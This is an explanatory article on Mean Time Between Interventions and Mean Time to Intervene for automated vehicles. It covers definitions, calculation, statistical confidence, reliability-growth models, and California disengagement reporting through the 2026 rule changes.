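# Mean Time Between Interventions and Mean Time to Intervene: measuring how drivers and operators take over from self-driving cars

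## What do the two metrics mean?

Mean Time Between Interventions (MTBI) is how long an automated car drives itself, on average, before a person takes over. Mean Time to Intervene (MTTI) is how long the person takes, on average, to take over once the situation requires it. MTBI is usually minutes or hours, while MTTI is usually seconds. The person may be an ordinary driver, a safety driver (someone trained to supervise a test vehicle and take the controls when necessary) or a remote operator, who advises or directs the vehicle over a data link.

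Suppose a car drives itself on a motorway for three hours without help, then reaches roadworks where temporary lines cross the old ones. The software follows the wrong lines, and the car begins to drift towards a row of cones. No alarm sounds, but the driver sees the cones and turns the wheel four seconds after the drift began. She steers for two minutes, until the roadworks end, then switches the automation back on.

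The three hours count toward MTBI, which is the total time under automation over many drives divided by the number of interventions. A drive with no interventions therefore increases the total time but not the number of interventions. The four seconds count toward MTTI. Strictly, they are also automated time, since the automation is still driving until she acts, but they hardly matter next to three hours. The two minutes of manual driving count toward neither metric, although some authors have used versions of both names for that period.

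The four-second figure is invented but plausible. The University of Southampton's *Driverless cars* (2017) describes a study in which drivers with no other task took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control.

### Who has to notice

SAE International, a US-based standards organisation, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. For the two metrics, the important difference between levels is who must watch the road and who must respond.

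At Level 2 the car controls speed and steering together, typically by combining adaptive cruise control with lane centring. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* stresses that a human supervisor still has to keep track of the road and intervene when necessary. The roadworks drive is at Level 2. At Level 3, according to Robohub's *Split second decisions*, drivers may let their attention wander as long as they can safely intervene when the car signals that they should. This signal is called a takeover request. At Level 4 the people inside have no duty to respond while the car is within its operational design domain, which is the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the automation should work. At Level 5 they have no duty to respond under any conditions.

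The starting point for measuring MTTI therefore depends on the level of automation. At Level 3, timing normally starts with the takeover request. At Level 2, it starts with the hazard or error, which may come without warning (a silent failure), so part of the measured time is the driver noticing the problem. In experiments by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, researchers tested prompts that bring a distracted driver's attention back to the road for Level 2, and takeover requests for Level 3. Averages for the two levels are not directly comparable, because only the Level 2 average includes the time drivers take to notice the problem unaided.

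A car's automation level describes the intended product, so a prototype of a Level 4 car may carry a safety driver who does a Level 2 supervisor's job. In *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics*, Paz, Lai and colleagues (2020) proposed MTBI as a benchmark for Levels 3 to 5, but a trained safety driver continuously supervised the electric vehicle they used to deliver mail around the UC San Diego campus.

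### Interventions, takeover requests and disengagements

An intervention occurs when a person takes over some or all of the driving, whether or not the car requested it. The University of York makes the same distinction between requested takeovers and those that drivers initiate themselves. A disengagement occurs when the person or the system switches off automated driving. California requires companies that test automated cars on its roads to report their disengagements every year, which is why the term is so common in published figures.

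One event can be all of these at once, and often is, but they can also occur separately. The roadworks drive had an intervention but no takeover request. If a driver sleeps through a takeover request, no intervention follows; a researcher quoted by Robohub suggests that a car that detects an unfit driver could stop in the safety lane instead of handing back control. A driver who brakes while the lane-centring system keeps steering has intervened without disengaging all of the automation.

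Lu, Cabrall and colleagues offer a way to describe partial takeovers. They define a driving state by who performs each primary task (steering, speed control and monitoring), and a transition as the process of moving from one state to another. A driver who only brakes takes over speed control without changing who steers.

How broadly to define "intervention" is a matter of choice. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, defines it as a temporary, unplanned change to an automated process, after which the automation continues. In his examples, the driver of a self-parking car may stop it while a group of small children passes, or take the wheel and finish parking by hand to keep the tyres off the ground around a tree. Both count as interventions for MTBI. Herrmann also includes a case where the driver stands between the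 car and the tree, so that the sensors detect an obstacle and the car changes direction sooner. A count for MTBI would leave this out, because the driver has not taken over any of the driving.

In practice, what counts as an intervention depends largely on the recording equipment. Paz and colleagues fitted their vehicle with a device that logged when the automation went on and off, so in their data an intervention and a disengagement are in effect the same event. Such a log would not include a correction that left the automation running.

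### The analogy with failure and repair

Both names follow a pattern from reliability engineering. A National Academies report on communications equipment for traffic systems gives the standard pair. Mean Time Between Failures (MTBF) is the average time from one failure to the next, or one divided by the failure rate. Mean time to repair (MTTR) is the average time it takes to return the equipment to service. Together they give availability, the share of time in which the equipment does its job:

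$$\text{availability} = \frac{\text{MTBF}}{\text{MTBF} + \text{MTTR}}$$

A typical goal in telecommunications is 99.98 per cent, which leaves about two hours out of service in a year.

The availability formula gives the share of driving time that the automation handles if interventions are counted as failures and the manual driving that follows is counted as repair. On the San Diego mail runs, the automation drove for about 106 seconds on average before an intervention, and the safety driver then kept control for about 12.5 seconds. Availability was therefore roughly 90 per cent, which is useful to know about a prototype.

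The formula makes no sense for the delay before the takeover. During the four seconds in the roadworks, the automation was on and steering at the cones, so nothing was out of service in a repair engineer's sense. Those seconds matter because of what can happen in them, not because of their share of the journey.

The analogy is also imperfect because a machine can fail with nobody watching, whereas an intervention requires a person to decide to take over, and that decision need not follow a failure. On one of the San Diego routes, metal bollards protecting a pedestrian walkway leave the vehicle about 11 centimetres on each side. The safety driver took over there quite often because the gap was narrow, although nothing had broken. A failure can also occur without an intervention, for example if the software misjudges a lane on an empty road and recovers without the driver noticing. The simplest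 reliability models also assume that failures arrive at a constant rate, but the San Diego interventions clustered around intersections, construction sites and places where the vehicle mixed with pedestrians.

The car industry also uses MTBF. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024), written for a company that sells driving automation, describes it as a benchmark for whether a self-driving system has accidents or causes harm less often than an average human. A failure in that sense is a crash or something close to it, so the same car could have an MTBI of a few hours and an MTBF of many thousands.

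### Where the names come from, and what "time to intervene" can mean

*A Preliminary Study of Peer-to-Peer Human-Robot Interaction* (Fong, Scholtz and colleagues, 2006) names both metrics in a discussion of building things on the Moon. It reports on tests that a NASA-led project ran in November 2005. Two people in spacesuits fetched panels and placed them on a frame. A humanoid robot called Robonaut simulated welding the seams, a rover called K10 inspected the welds, and a third person helped from inside a mock-up habitat. The metrics address how robots that need help affect an astronaut's working day. An astronaut who has finished her own part of the job can go back inside and risk having to come out again if a robot gets stuck, or she can stay in her spacesuit in case one does.

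Fong and colleagues defined MTBI as the mean time that the human-robot system operates normally, outside intervention, and likened it to MTBF. That is very close to the definition for cars. They defined MTTI as the mean time that humans and robots spend in intervention, and likened it to mean time to repair. In the roadworks drive, this would be the two minutes at the wheel, not the four seconds before them. The boundary is a bit blurred, because the factors they expect to lengthen MTTI include communication lag and the distance between human and robot, which would also delay the start of an intervention.

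In the NASA model, a long MTTI leaves the astronauts less time for other work, and a modest rise in MTBI can make up for an MTTI that is large or uncertain. That result doesn't apply to cars when MTTI means the delay before the driver takes over. A longer MTBI makes late takeovers rarer, but each one is just as late and can still put the car into the cones.

Fong and colleagues may have taken the names of the two metrics from a manuscript by Shah, Saleh and Hoffman. They cite it for their reliability analysis, and it was under review at a journal at the time.

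Later papers do not use these terms consistently. *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)*, a 2018 review by Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues, lists MTBI next to "Mean Time Completing an Intervention", which, judging by its name, should be the NASA paper's MTTI. The review separately defines "intervention response time" as the time a human takes to intervene if a problem occurs, which is the delay before the intervention. Paz and colleagues do not cite the NASA paper; they extended measures that they had introduced in 2019. They split MTBI into an autonomous version and a manual one. The manual version is the average time the safety driver keeps control, so it measures the length of an intervention even though its name includes "between interventions".

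Research on ordinary drivers mostly calls the delay "takeover time". The British standards body BSI (2023) defines this as the time from the start of the takeover request to "significant intentional intervention" by the driver. BSI notes that drivers usually intervene using the accelerator, brake or steering, or a switch that overrides the automation.

Takeover time is also different from the time a driver has available, usually called the time budget. The University of York explains the time budget as the time between the onset of an event and an impending crash. A stricter definition ends it at the last moment when action can still prevent harm. If the car in the roadworks would have hit the first cone after seven seconds, and needed one second of steering to clear it, the budget was seven seconds by the first definition and six by the stricter one. The driver took four seconds. Liang's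 *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* separates the problem of predicting takeover time from that of deciding how large a budget to give different drivers in different situations.

| Duration | In the roadworks drive | Names in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the person takes control | 4 seconds | Takeover time, when a request starts the clock (BSI); intervention response time (Damacharla and colleagues) |
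| Time available before harm becomes unavoidable | 6 seconds | Time budget (Liang; the University of York counts up to the crash) |
| Manual driving until the automation resumes | 2 minutes | MTTI (Fong and colleagues); manual-mode MTBI (Paz and colleagues) |

From here on, MTTI means only the average delay between the moment an intervention becomes necessary, or the car requests one, and the person's effective control action. This differs from the NASA definition, but it fits the ordinary sense of "time to intervene", and it is what driving researchers have studied most, under the name "takeover time". In IT operations, MTTI commonly stands for "mean time to identify", the time it takes to find a fault.

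MTTI is close to takeover time but not identical. A silent failure has no takeover request, so BSI's definition of takeover time gives no starting point for the four seconds in the roadworks. The end point can also differ. If a driver grabs the wheel after two seconds and turns it towards the cones, she has acted intentionally, and a study of takeover time might stop timing there. For MTTI, timing continues until she steers away from the cones.

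## How is MTBI calculated from driving records?

Paz and colleagues pair MTBI with a distance version, Mean Distance Between Interventions (MDBI):

$$\text{MTBI} = \frac{\text{total uptime}}{\text{number of interventions}} \qquad \text{MDBI} = \frac{\text{total distance}}{\text{number of interventions}}$$

"Uptime" is ambiguous, because most trips contain both automated and manual driving. Paz and colleagues therefore split the record wherever the automation switches on or off, and calculate each metric separately for the two modes. With $N$ for the number of interventions:

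$$\text{MTBI}_A = \frac{\text{automated time}}{N} \qquad \text{MTBI}_M = \frac{\text{manual time}}{N}$$

$$\text{MDBI}_A = \frac{\text{automated distance}}{N} \qquad \text{MDBI}_M = \frac{\text{manual distance}}{N}$$

MTBI without a subscript means the automated version here.

MDBI equals MTBI multiplied by the car's average speed under automation. If a motorway car at 100 km/h and a campus cart at 13 km/h both average an hour between interventions, the car's MDBI is nearly eight times the cart's. Time is the more natural unit for measuring how long a driver sits with nothing to do, but distance is easier to compare with crash statistics, which usually count crashes per mile.

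Dividing totals is also better than averaging the gaps between interventions. Suppose a car drives itself for ten hours, with brief takeovers after two hours and after five. The two completed gaps last two and three hours, an average of 2.5 hours, but this leaves out the last five hours, which the car drove without help. Dividing all ten hours by the two interventions gives an MTBI of five hours.

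### The San Diego mail runs

The San Diego mail vehicle was a GEM e6 that Paz and colleagues had fitted with sensors and computer-operated controls. Over four months in the summer and autumn of 2019, it made 24 round trips of about 1.9 km each from the mailing centre to Warren College, and 29 of about 1.6 km each to Sixth College. One safety driver performed every intervention, while a second team member noted its type and the weather.

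Paz and colleagues took the timing from the logged on/off signal, not from those notes. The average period of manual driving lasted only about 12 seconds, so a note-taker who was three seconds late would have badly distorted the measurement. To get distance, they added up the short steps between successive positions, which the vehicle calculated by matching laser scans to a map.

The vehicle drove 89.9 km in 6.9 hours under automation, with these averages:

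| Period | Automated distance per intervention | Automated time per intervention | Manual distance per intervention | Manual time per intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2019 | 414 m | 114 s | 24 m | 12.8 s |
| Autumn 2019 | 283 m | 84 s | 19 m | 11.5 s |
| Overall | 380 m | 106 s | 23 m | 12.5 s |

Dividing 6.9 hours by 106 seconds gives about 235 interventions, a number Paz and colleagues do not report. The overall averages fit the seasonal ones only if about 175 of these interventions, roughly three quarters, happened in summer.

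In autumn, MTBI fell by 26 per cent and MDBI by 32 per cent. MDBI fell more because the vehicle also drove more slowly. Paz and colleagues attribute the drops to students moving in and starting classes, which put more people and traffic on the routes.

The two routes also differed in difficulty. About 22 per cent of the Warren trip ran along what the researchers call dynamic roads, such as alleys and pedestrian walkways without marked lanes, compared with 58 per cent of the Sixth College trip. They recommend comparing vehicles only on the same type of road, although their table of averages groups results by season, not by road type.

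They also drew "intervention maps", which divide the campus into a grid and colour each cell by its number of interventions. These maps are good for finding a difficult junction but less useful for comparing vehicles, because in the scaled version the worst cell always has the value 1, however many interventions it had. Cells near the mailing centre also have more interventions simply because every trip passes through them.

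### What to count

Automated driving time is easy to calculate from the on/off signal, but the total includes time when the vehicle is standing still. A robotaxi that waits for passengers at the kerb with its automation on would add hours to this total and raise its MTBI. Its MDBI would not change, which is a good reason to report both. A fleet could also exclude time spent below walking pace, but then the time a vehicle spends waiting correctly at a crossing would not count.

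Planned stops are harder to classify. A driver who switches off the automation in a parked vehicle at the end of a trip produces the same signal as one who grabs the wheel to avoid a cyclist, but the first isn't an intervention because there is no driving left to take over. The bollards on the Warren route are a less clear case, because the safety driver knew that the gap was narrow and may have planned to take over before reaching it. If the driver did so once on each of the 24 trips, leaving those takeovers out would raise the MTBI from 106 to about 118 seconds. They should probably be counted, since the gap was on the vehicle's normal route and a person had to drive through it. A company should set its rule for planned takeovers before testing starts, so that it can't label awkward ones "planned" afterwards.

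Researchers don't always agree on whether to count takeovers that the driver decides to make. Two papers use the disengagement reports that companies file in California. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes a disengagement as a case where the car detects a failure and tells the driver to take control. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) also includes takeovers that the driver starts because continuing seems unsafe. If drivers start many of the takeovers, the narrower definition would give a much longer MTBI. Under the wider definition, MTBI depends partly on how cautious the driver is.

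Takeovers in quick succession also complicate the count. Suppose a driver brakes for a cyclist, hands back control after three seconds, and brakes again two seconds later. The on/off signal shows two interventions, but it would show one if the driver had kept control for six seconds.

Ma, He and colleagues (2026) provide figures for this effect in *AURA*. AURA is a system that lets a remote person guide a delivery robot along pavements. To estimate how often people would have to step in, they ran AURA and several other navigation models on recorded video from 29 eventful scenarios. Each model proposed a path five times a second, and software flagged that a person should take over if the path overlapped an obstacle or departed from the route a human operator had taken. Ma and colleagues assumed that each takeover lasted a fixed time, and repeated the calculation for different lengths.

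The results for MBRA, one of the models compared with AURA, show how much the assumption matters. The last column gives the MTBI calculated from those results using the formula.

| Assumed length of takeover | Takeovers per second | Share of time under human control | Implied MTBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 0.757 | 15.1% | 1.1 s |
| 1 s | 0.305 | 30.5% | 2.3 s |
| 2 s | 0.211 | 41.6% | 2.8 s |
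| 3 s | 0.164 | 48.1% | 3.2 s |

The MTBI nearly triples even though the navigation model and the video stay the same. Ma and colleagues explain that a person who stays in control longer is already driving when the next problem comes, so that problem does not add a takeover. The person's share of the work more than triples, but anyone who looked only at takeover frequency would conclude that the robot had become more independent.

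The effect is extreme here because the robot needed help every second or so, in scenarios chosen because they were eventful. In a car with an MTBI of several hours, keeping control for two minutes instead of one would rarely prevent another intervention from being counted, unless interventions came in clusters, as many do at roadworks, for example. A simple remedy is to treat takeovers less than, say, ten seconds apart as one event, and to publish the manual average next to the automated one.

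### How precise is the average?

Suppose a test car drives for 120 hours under automation, and its safety driver takes over 15 times. Its MTBI is 120 / 15 = 8 hours. If the safety driver spends a total of 30 minutes at the controls, each takeover lasts two minutes on average. The MTBI can also depend on whether takeovers that happen close together are merged. If three of the takeovers came within ten seconds of an earlier one, counting each cluster as one intervention would leave 12 interventions and an MTBI of 10 hours.

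Fifteen is a small number, and the same car on the same roads might well have needed 11 interventions or 20. Analysts usually account for this variation by treating interventions as a Poisson process, in which they occur independently and at a constant average rate. They can then calculate which true values of MTBI are compatible with 15 interventions in 120 hours.

If the true MTBI were 4.9 hours, about 25 interventions would be normal, and there would be only a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing 15 or fewer. If it were 14.3 hours, about eight would be normal, and there would be a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing 15 or more. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval therefore runs from about 4.9 to 14.3 hours. For $T$ automated hours and $N$ interventions, its ends are

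$$\frac{2T}{\chi^2_{0.975,\,2N+2}} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{2T}{\chi^2_{0.025,\,2N}}$$

where $\chi^2_{p,\,d}$ is the value below which a chi-square variable with $d$ degrees of freedom falls with probability $p$. Spreadsheets and statistical tables both supply it.

This version assumes that the test stops after a set number of hours. Reliability Analytics' calculator for such intervals has a separate case for tests that stop after a set number of failures. If the team had planned to stop at the fifteenth intervention, the lower end of the interval would be 5.1 hours instead of 4.9.

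More driving narrows the interval slowly. With 60 interventions in 480 hours, the MTBI is still eight hours and the interval is 6.2 to 10.5 hours, so four times the driving has roughly halved its width. The San Diego study had few hours but many interventions, so its overall average is fairly precise, with an interval of about 93 to 121 seconds. Its seasonal comparison is less certain, because the summer MTBI was 1.35 times the autumn one but the 95 per cent interval for that ratio runs from about 1.0 to 1.8. The data therefore only just support a real difference, and even this may overstate the evidence because the interventions clustered in certain places.

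#### No interventions at all

If the safety driver never takes over in 120 hours, the formula divides by zero. Paz and colleagues treat the MTBI as infinite in that case, which is reasonable for describing an ideal system but not for estimating MTBI from a finite test. It is more useful to estimate how short the true MTBI could be.

If the true MTBI is $m$ hours, the chance of no interventions in 120 hours is $e^{-120/m}$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

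$$m = \frac{120}{\ln 20} \approx 40 \text{ hours}$$

The test supports an MTBI of at least about 40 hours, with 95 per cent confidence. It doesn't support a claim of 120 hours, because a car with that MTBI would get through 120 hours without help 37 per cent of the time. A test with no interventions doesn't need a chi-square table, according to *Zero Failure Calculations*, a page in the software vendor PTC's manual.

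As a rule of thumb, showing a given MTBI requires driving about three times that long without an intervention. For rare events, this takes a huge amount of driving. *Certified Control* (2021), a paper on safety checks for self-driving cars, cites 275 million miles as the distance needed to show with 95 per cent confidence that automated cars have a lower fatality rate than human drivers, who have about one death per 100 million miles.

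Requiring a test drive with no interventions also fails many reliable cars. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* balances consumer's risk, the chance of accepting a car that isn't reliable enough, against producer's risk, the chance of rejecting one that is. Suppose a regulator wants at most a 5 per cent chance of accepting a car whose MTBI is only 40 hours. A test of 120 hours with no interventions achieves this, but a car with an MTBI of 120 hours fails it 63 per cent of the time. A test that allows up to three interventions has the same consumer's risk and fails the better car only about 26 per cent of the time, but it takes 310 hours, more than twice as much driving.

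### When the rate changes

All these intervals depend on the assumption that an intervention is as likely in the last hour of testing as in the first. A change of route can make this false. Suppose the team drove 100 of the 120 hours on motorways, with five interventions, and 20 in a city, with ten. The MTBI is then 20 hours on motorways and two hours in the city. If the team drives 60 hours on each next month, it should expect about 33 interventions and an MTBI of 3.6 hours, less than half the earlier eight hours, even though the car drives as well as before.

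Software updates are the other common cause. Suppose instead that the car had 12 interventions in its first 60 hours and three in the next 60, after an update. The MTBI rose from five to 20 hours, and the combined figure of eight hours describes neither version. If the update had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3.5 per cent of the time, so the update probably helped. The size of the improvement is much less clear, since three interventions in 60 hours are compatible with an MTBI between 6.8 and 97 hours.

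*Certified Control* argues that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier miles. That seems right for a claim about very rare crashes, because a small change could introduce a new way to fail. It is probably too strict for interventions, since most of the car's behaviour usually carries over from one version to the next.

Reliability engineers have an older version of this problem. In writing about the testing of defence equipment, the National Academies contrast the assumption that a repair leaves a system "as good as new" with the assumption that it leaves it "as bad as old". A takeover is not a repair in either sense. The driver gets the car past the roadworks, but the software will make the same mistake there tomorrow. The repair happens when engineers change the software, which may be weeks later.

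Reliability-growth models describe a system that improves through such repairs. In the well-known Crow-AMSAA model, the expected number of interventions by time $t$ is $at^b$, where $b$ is below 1 if interventions are becoming rarer. The current MTBI is the cumulative average divided by $b$. If $b$ were 0.6 in the example of 120 hours and 15 interventions, the current MTBI would be about 13 hours, compared with a cumulative average of eight.

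*A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) uses both approaches in its testing schedule, applying the Crow-AMSAA model while developers are still changing the system and a constant-rate Poisson test once it is stable. Under the paper's assumptions, the Poisson test takes 9 to 10 months for robotaxis and 2 to 3 months for industrial and mining vehicles. Those figures are for failures much rarer than interventions, but the same sequence suits MTBI. Developers can track the trend in MTBI while they change the software, then freeze the software and measure MTBI.

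#### Recurrent-event models

Hong and colleagues fitted models with a changing rate to two years of California disengagements, from December 2017 to November 2019. They chose the four companies with extensive testing in that period: Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox. Their basic equation is

$$\lambda_i(t) = \lambda_0(t)\,x_i(t)$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is the distance that vehicle $i$ drove on day $t$, in thousands of miles, and $\lambda_0(t)$ is the fleet's disengagement rate per thousand miles on that day. Their product is the expected number of disengagements for that vehicle on that day. If $\lambda_0$ is constant, its best estimate is total disengagements divided by total miles, which is the reciprocal of MDBI. If it changes, $1/\lambda_0(t)$ is the MDBI on day $t$, in thousands of miles.

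To estimate $\lambda_0(t)$, Hong and colleagues looked for the curves that made the actual disengagement dates most likely. They tried three standard curves from software reliability and a more flexible one that can follow irregular changes. The companies reported mileage only by month, so the researchers spread each month's miles evenly over its days.

| Company | Disengagements | Average miles between them | Modelled miles between them, start to end |
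|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 12,100 | 10,000 to 20,000 |
| Cruise | 154 | 8,300 | 5,000 to 20,000 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 4,400 | 100 to 10,000 |
| Zoox | 58 | 1,700 | 1,700 throughout |

The modelled distances are approximate, but they show that a two-year average can be misleading. Cruise had caught up with Waymo by the end of the period, although its two-year average was about a third lower. Pony AI appeared to improve a hundredfold, but its starting rate is very uncertain because all its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two vehicles that drove very little.

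A later analysis of the same data found the improvement at Waymo less certain. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, counted disengagements by company and month, allowed for mileage, and estimated the average monthly change in the rate (Yili Hong is an author of both papers). The rate fell by about 7 per cent a month at Cruise and 14 per cent at Pony AI, and stayed flat at Zoox. At Waymo it fell by about 2 per cent a month, which would add up to a drop of roughly 40 per cent over two years.

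However, Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as a Poisson process allows, which statisticians call overdispersion. This can happen when interventions cluster, or when the fleet changes its routes or vehicles from month to month. After Pan and colleagues allowed for overdispersion, the plausible range for Waymo's monthly change ran from a fall of about 5 per cent to a rise of about 1 per cent. They recommend continuing to monitor Waymo rather than reporting progress. The declines at Cruise and Pony AI remained clear.

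The same correction is useful for a single test car. If the 15 interventions in the worked example were as uneven as Waymo's, the interval for an MTBI of eight hours would widen from 4.9–14.3 hours to about 3.9–16.4 hours.

Neither analysis could separate the effect of better software from that of easier driving, because the California data do not include the speed or road type for each disengagement. A company that moved its tests from city streets to motorways would seem to improve under both models. The company can avoid this by recording road type, speed and software version for every hour of driving, not just for every intervention, and then estimating a separate rate for each.

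## What do published intervention figures show?

The disengagement data in those models came from the annual reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required. New rules ended that requirement in April 2026, so the reports for 2025 are the last full set. They imply an average of about 19,000 miles between disengagements for Waymo, 61,000 for Zoox and 650 for Nuro, which supplies the driving technology for Uber's planned robotaxis. At an average speed of 20 mph, those distances correspond to MTBIs of roughly 960, 3,000 and 32 hours.

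### Who reported, and what they counted

The duty to report began in 2014 and applied to every manufacturer with a testing permit, whether or not its cars carried a safety driver, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). By June 2026, 36 companies had a permit to test with a safety driver and six had received a permit to test without one, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing.

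Each company reported its automated miles and the circumstances of each disengagement. The miles were fairly simple to count, because *Section 227.02* of the California Code of Regulations defined a car as driving itself whenever its self-driving technology was engaged, whether or not a person was supervising.

Deciding what counted as a disengagement took more judgement. Under the old rules, switching off the automation counted if the technology had detectably failed, or if safety required the test driver to take immediate manual control. For a car with no driver, it counted if the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required it. If the driver who steered away from the cones in the roadworks had been testing a car in California, her takeover would clearly have counted. Taking over because a junction looked awkward might not have counted, depending on whether the company thought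 safety required it.

California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), which explains the new rules, describes the old reporting duty more broadly, saying that companies had to report any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. The 2025 counts do not fit that description. Zoox reported 20 disengagements in about 1.2 million miles. Even at 200 miles per car per day, that distance would take about 6,000 car-days, and somebody presumably switched off the automation at the end of most of them. Zoox must have left out routine switch-offs, as the legal definition allowed. The Robot Report, a trade publication, noted in its coverage of the 2023 reports that each company had to decide for itself what counted as a disengagement.

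The reports also omitted much of the driving. Companies did not have to include private roads, other states, simulation or systems below Level 3, so the driver assistance in ordinary cars never appeared. The largest gap was driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can charge passengers. According to the committee's paper, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. All companies' test miles totaled about 23 million in the three reporting years to November 2025, so most of Waymo's driving cannot have been in the reports.

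### The figures for 2025

The campaign group Consumer Watchdog (2026) published totals from the DMV's data to argue that Nuro's technology is not ready for Uber's robotaxis. The last three columns convert the group's averages into MTBI at different assumed speeds.

| Company | Automated miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | MTBI at 10 mph | MTBI at 20 mph | MTBI at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
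| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | 6,070 h | 3,030 h | 2,020 h |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | 1,920 h | 960 h | 640 h |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | 65 h | 32 h | 22 h |

The published totals give miles but not hours, so converting them to hours requires guessing the average speed. Twenty mph is plausible for city driving, but a fleet in dense traffic might average 10 mph and one that often used faster roads might average 30. Raising the guess from 10 to 30 mph cuts every MTBI by two thirds.

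The companies' ranking by MTBI is less sensitive to speed. Waymo would have the longer MTBI only if Zoox's cars averaged more than three times the speed of Waymo's. Zoox recorded only 20 events, but the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its average distance between them, about 39,000 miles, is still twice Waymo's average.

A safety driver supervising a car at 20 mph for 40 hours a week would go about a year and a half between reported disengagements at Zoox and about four working days at Nuro. Drivers at both companies probably took over much more often, because the companies did not have to report takeovers they considered unnecessary for safety.

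Consumer Watchdog's totals probably cover only cars with a safety driver. The three companies' miles total 4.7 million, while the DMV's total for all companies was over 9 million. The committee's paper reports 4.192 million miles of testing without a driver, which would account for most of the difference. Leaving out those miles makes sense for MTBI, because a driverless car has nobody on board to take over.

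Driverless cars covered nearly half of the test miles in 2025, which makes the averages harder to interpret. The year before, they covered about an eighth, or 552,895 of 4,498,066 miles, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). If a company removes the safety driver where its software works best and keeps one for new areas and new versions, its supervised cars are left with the harder driving. Their MTBI could then fall while the fleet as a whole improved.

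Nuro's figures show how hard it is to explain a change from totals alone. Its average fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. The fall is very unlikely to be due to chance, since the averages are based on 103 disengagements in the first year and 244 in the second. Consumer Watchdog takes it as evidence against the technology, but a new vehicle, harder routes or stricter reporting could also have caused it. Waymo and Zoox both improved over the same period, but their gains could also have causes other than better technology.

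When the DMV released the data, it said the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". They show that Nuro reported disengagements far more often per mile than the other two, but not how much of the difference came from the cars.

### What replaced the reports

The California DMV at first planned to expand disengagement reporting. A January 2026 draft of the new rules shows an earlier version as deleted text (California DMV, 2026). That version would have required monthly reports and counted any deactivation the test driver considered appropriate, as well as some interventions by remote staff.

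Manufacturers objected that drivers often switch off the automation for discretionary or routine reasons, which don't necessarily indicate a fault. The DMV agreed and dropped disengagement reporting. The manufacturers had an interest in the outcome, but their argument is reasonable when the purpose is to find faults. It is weaker for measuring how often a car needs a person, because a driver who takes over as a precaution still has to drive.

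The new rules took effect on April 28, 2026, but the duty to file the new reports began 120 days later, on August 26. Under the timetable in the January draft, companies must report on September, the first full month, by October 15.

Companies testing with a safety driver now report each takeover in response to what the rules call a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". This means a malfunction that prevents the automation from reliably doing its share of the driving on a sustained basis, including cases where its performance is degraded. Each report gives the time, place and cause. Companies also report their automated miles monthly, so it will still be possible to calculate the average distance between reported takeovers.

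That average will not be comparable with the 2025 figures. For example, if a quarter of Nuro's 244 disengagements had followed a system failure and the rest had been precautions or responses to poor driving decisions, Nuro would have reported 61 events under the new rule. Its average would have risen from 646 to about 2,600 miles without any change in the cars.

What counts as a malfunction is also uncertain. A failed sensor plainly does, but it is less clear whether a car has malfunctioned if all its equipment works but its software follows the wrong lines through roadworks. A company that classed such errors as ordinary driving mistakes would report fewer failures than one that classed them as degraded performance. The January draft does remove one kind of discretion by requiring companies to report a failure even if a simulation predicts that it would have been harmless.

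For cars without a driver, the new measure is the "vehicle immobilization". An immobilization occurs when a car stops in an active traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, either on the spot or remotely. A car that resumes driving after advice from a remote assistant would not count. The committee's paper cites Waymo cars that stopped when a power cut disabled San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025. Those cars eventually completed their trips, so many might fall outside the definition.

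Companies must also state how many minutes an immobilised car stood still before a person drove it. The average of those times would be a kind of MTTI, but for a car blocking a lane rather than one drifting towards an obstacle.

The new system covers some driving that the old one missed. The committee's paper says that companies with deployment permits must report immobilisations, system failures and miles as well. Companies must also report sudden braking during testing on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. Braking counts as sudden if the car's speed drops by at least 3 metres per second, with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. Sudden braking can reveal a problem even when nobody takes over, so it may be useful alongside MTBI, but it should not be added to the count of interventions.

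### Earlier disengagements, and driver assistance in traffic

Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2018), in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, analysed earlier California reports covering 5,328 disengagements over 1,116,605 automated miles. The average was 210 miles between disengagements, or about ten hours at 20 mph. Waymo's 2025 average is roughly 90 times as long, but this compares one company with a dozen, and their reporting practices may have differed.

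Banerjee and colleagues used language-processing software to sort the companies' written descriptions of disengagements by cause. They attributed 64 per cent of the disengagements to the machine-learning systems that perceive the surroundings and decide how to drive. This figure helps show where engineers needed to work, but it relies on the companies' own explanations, some of which were very brief.

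Some companies also reported how long their safety drivers needed to take over after an alert, and the average was about 0.85 seconds. That average is weak evidence of how quickly an ordinary driver would notice a failure that triggered no alert.

The same records included 42 accidents, or one for every 127 disengagements. An accident could happen without a disengagement, for instance if another driver hit the car from behind, so this ratio is not the probability that a disengagement ended in a crash.

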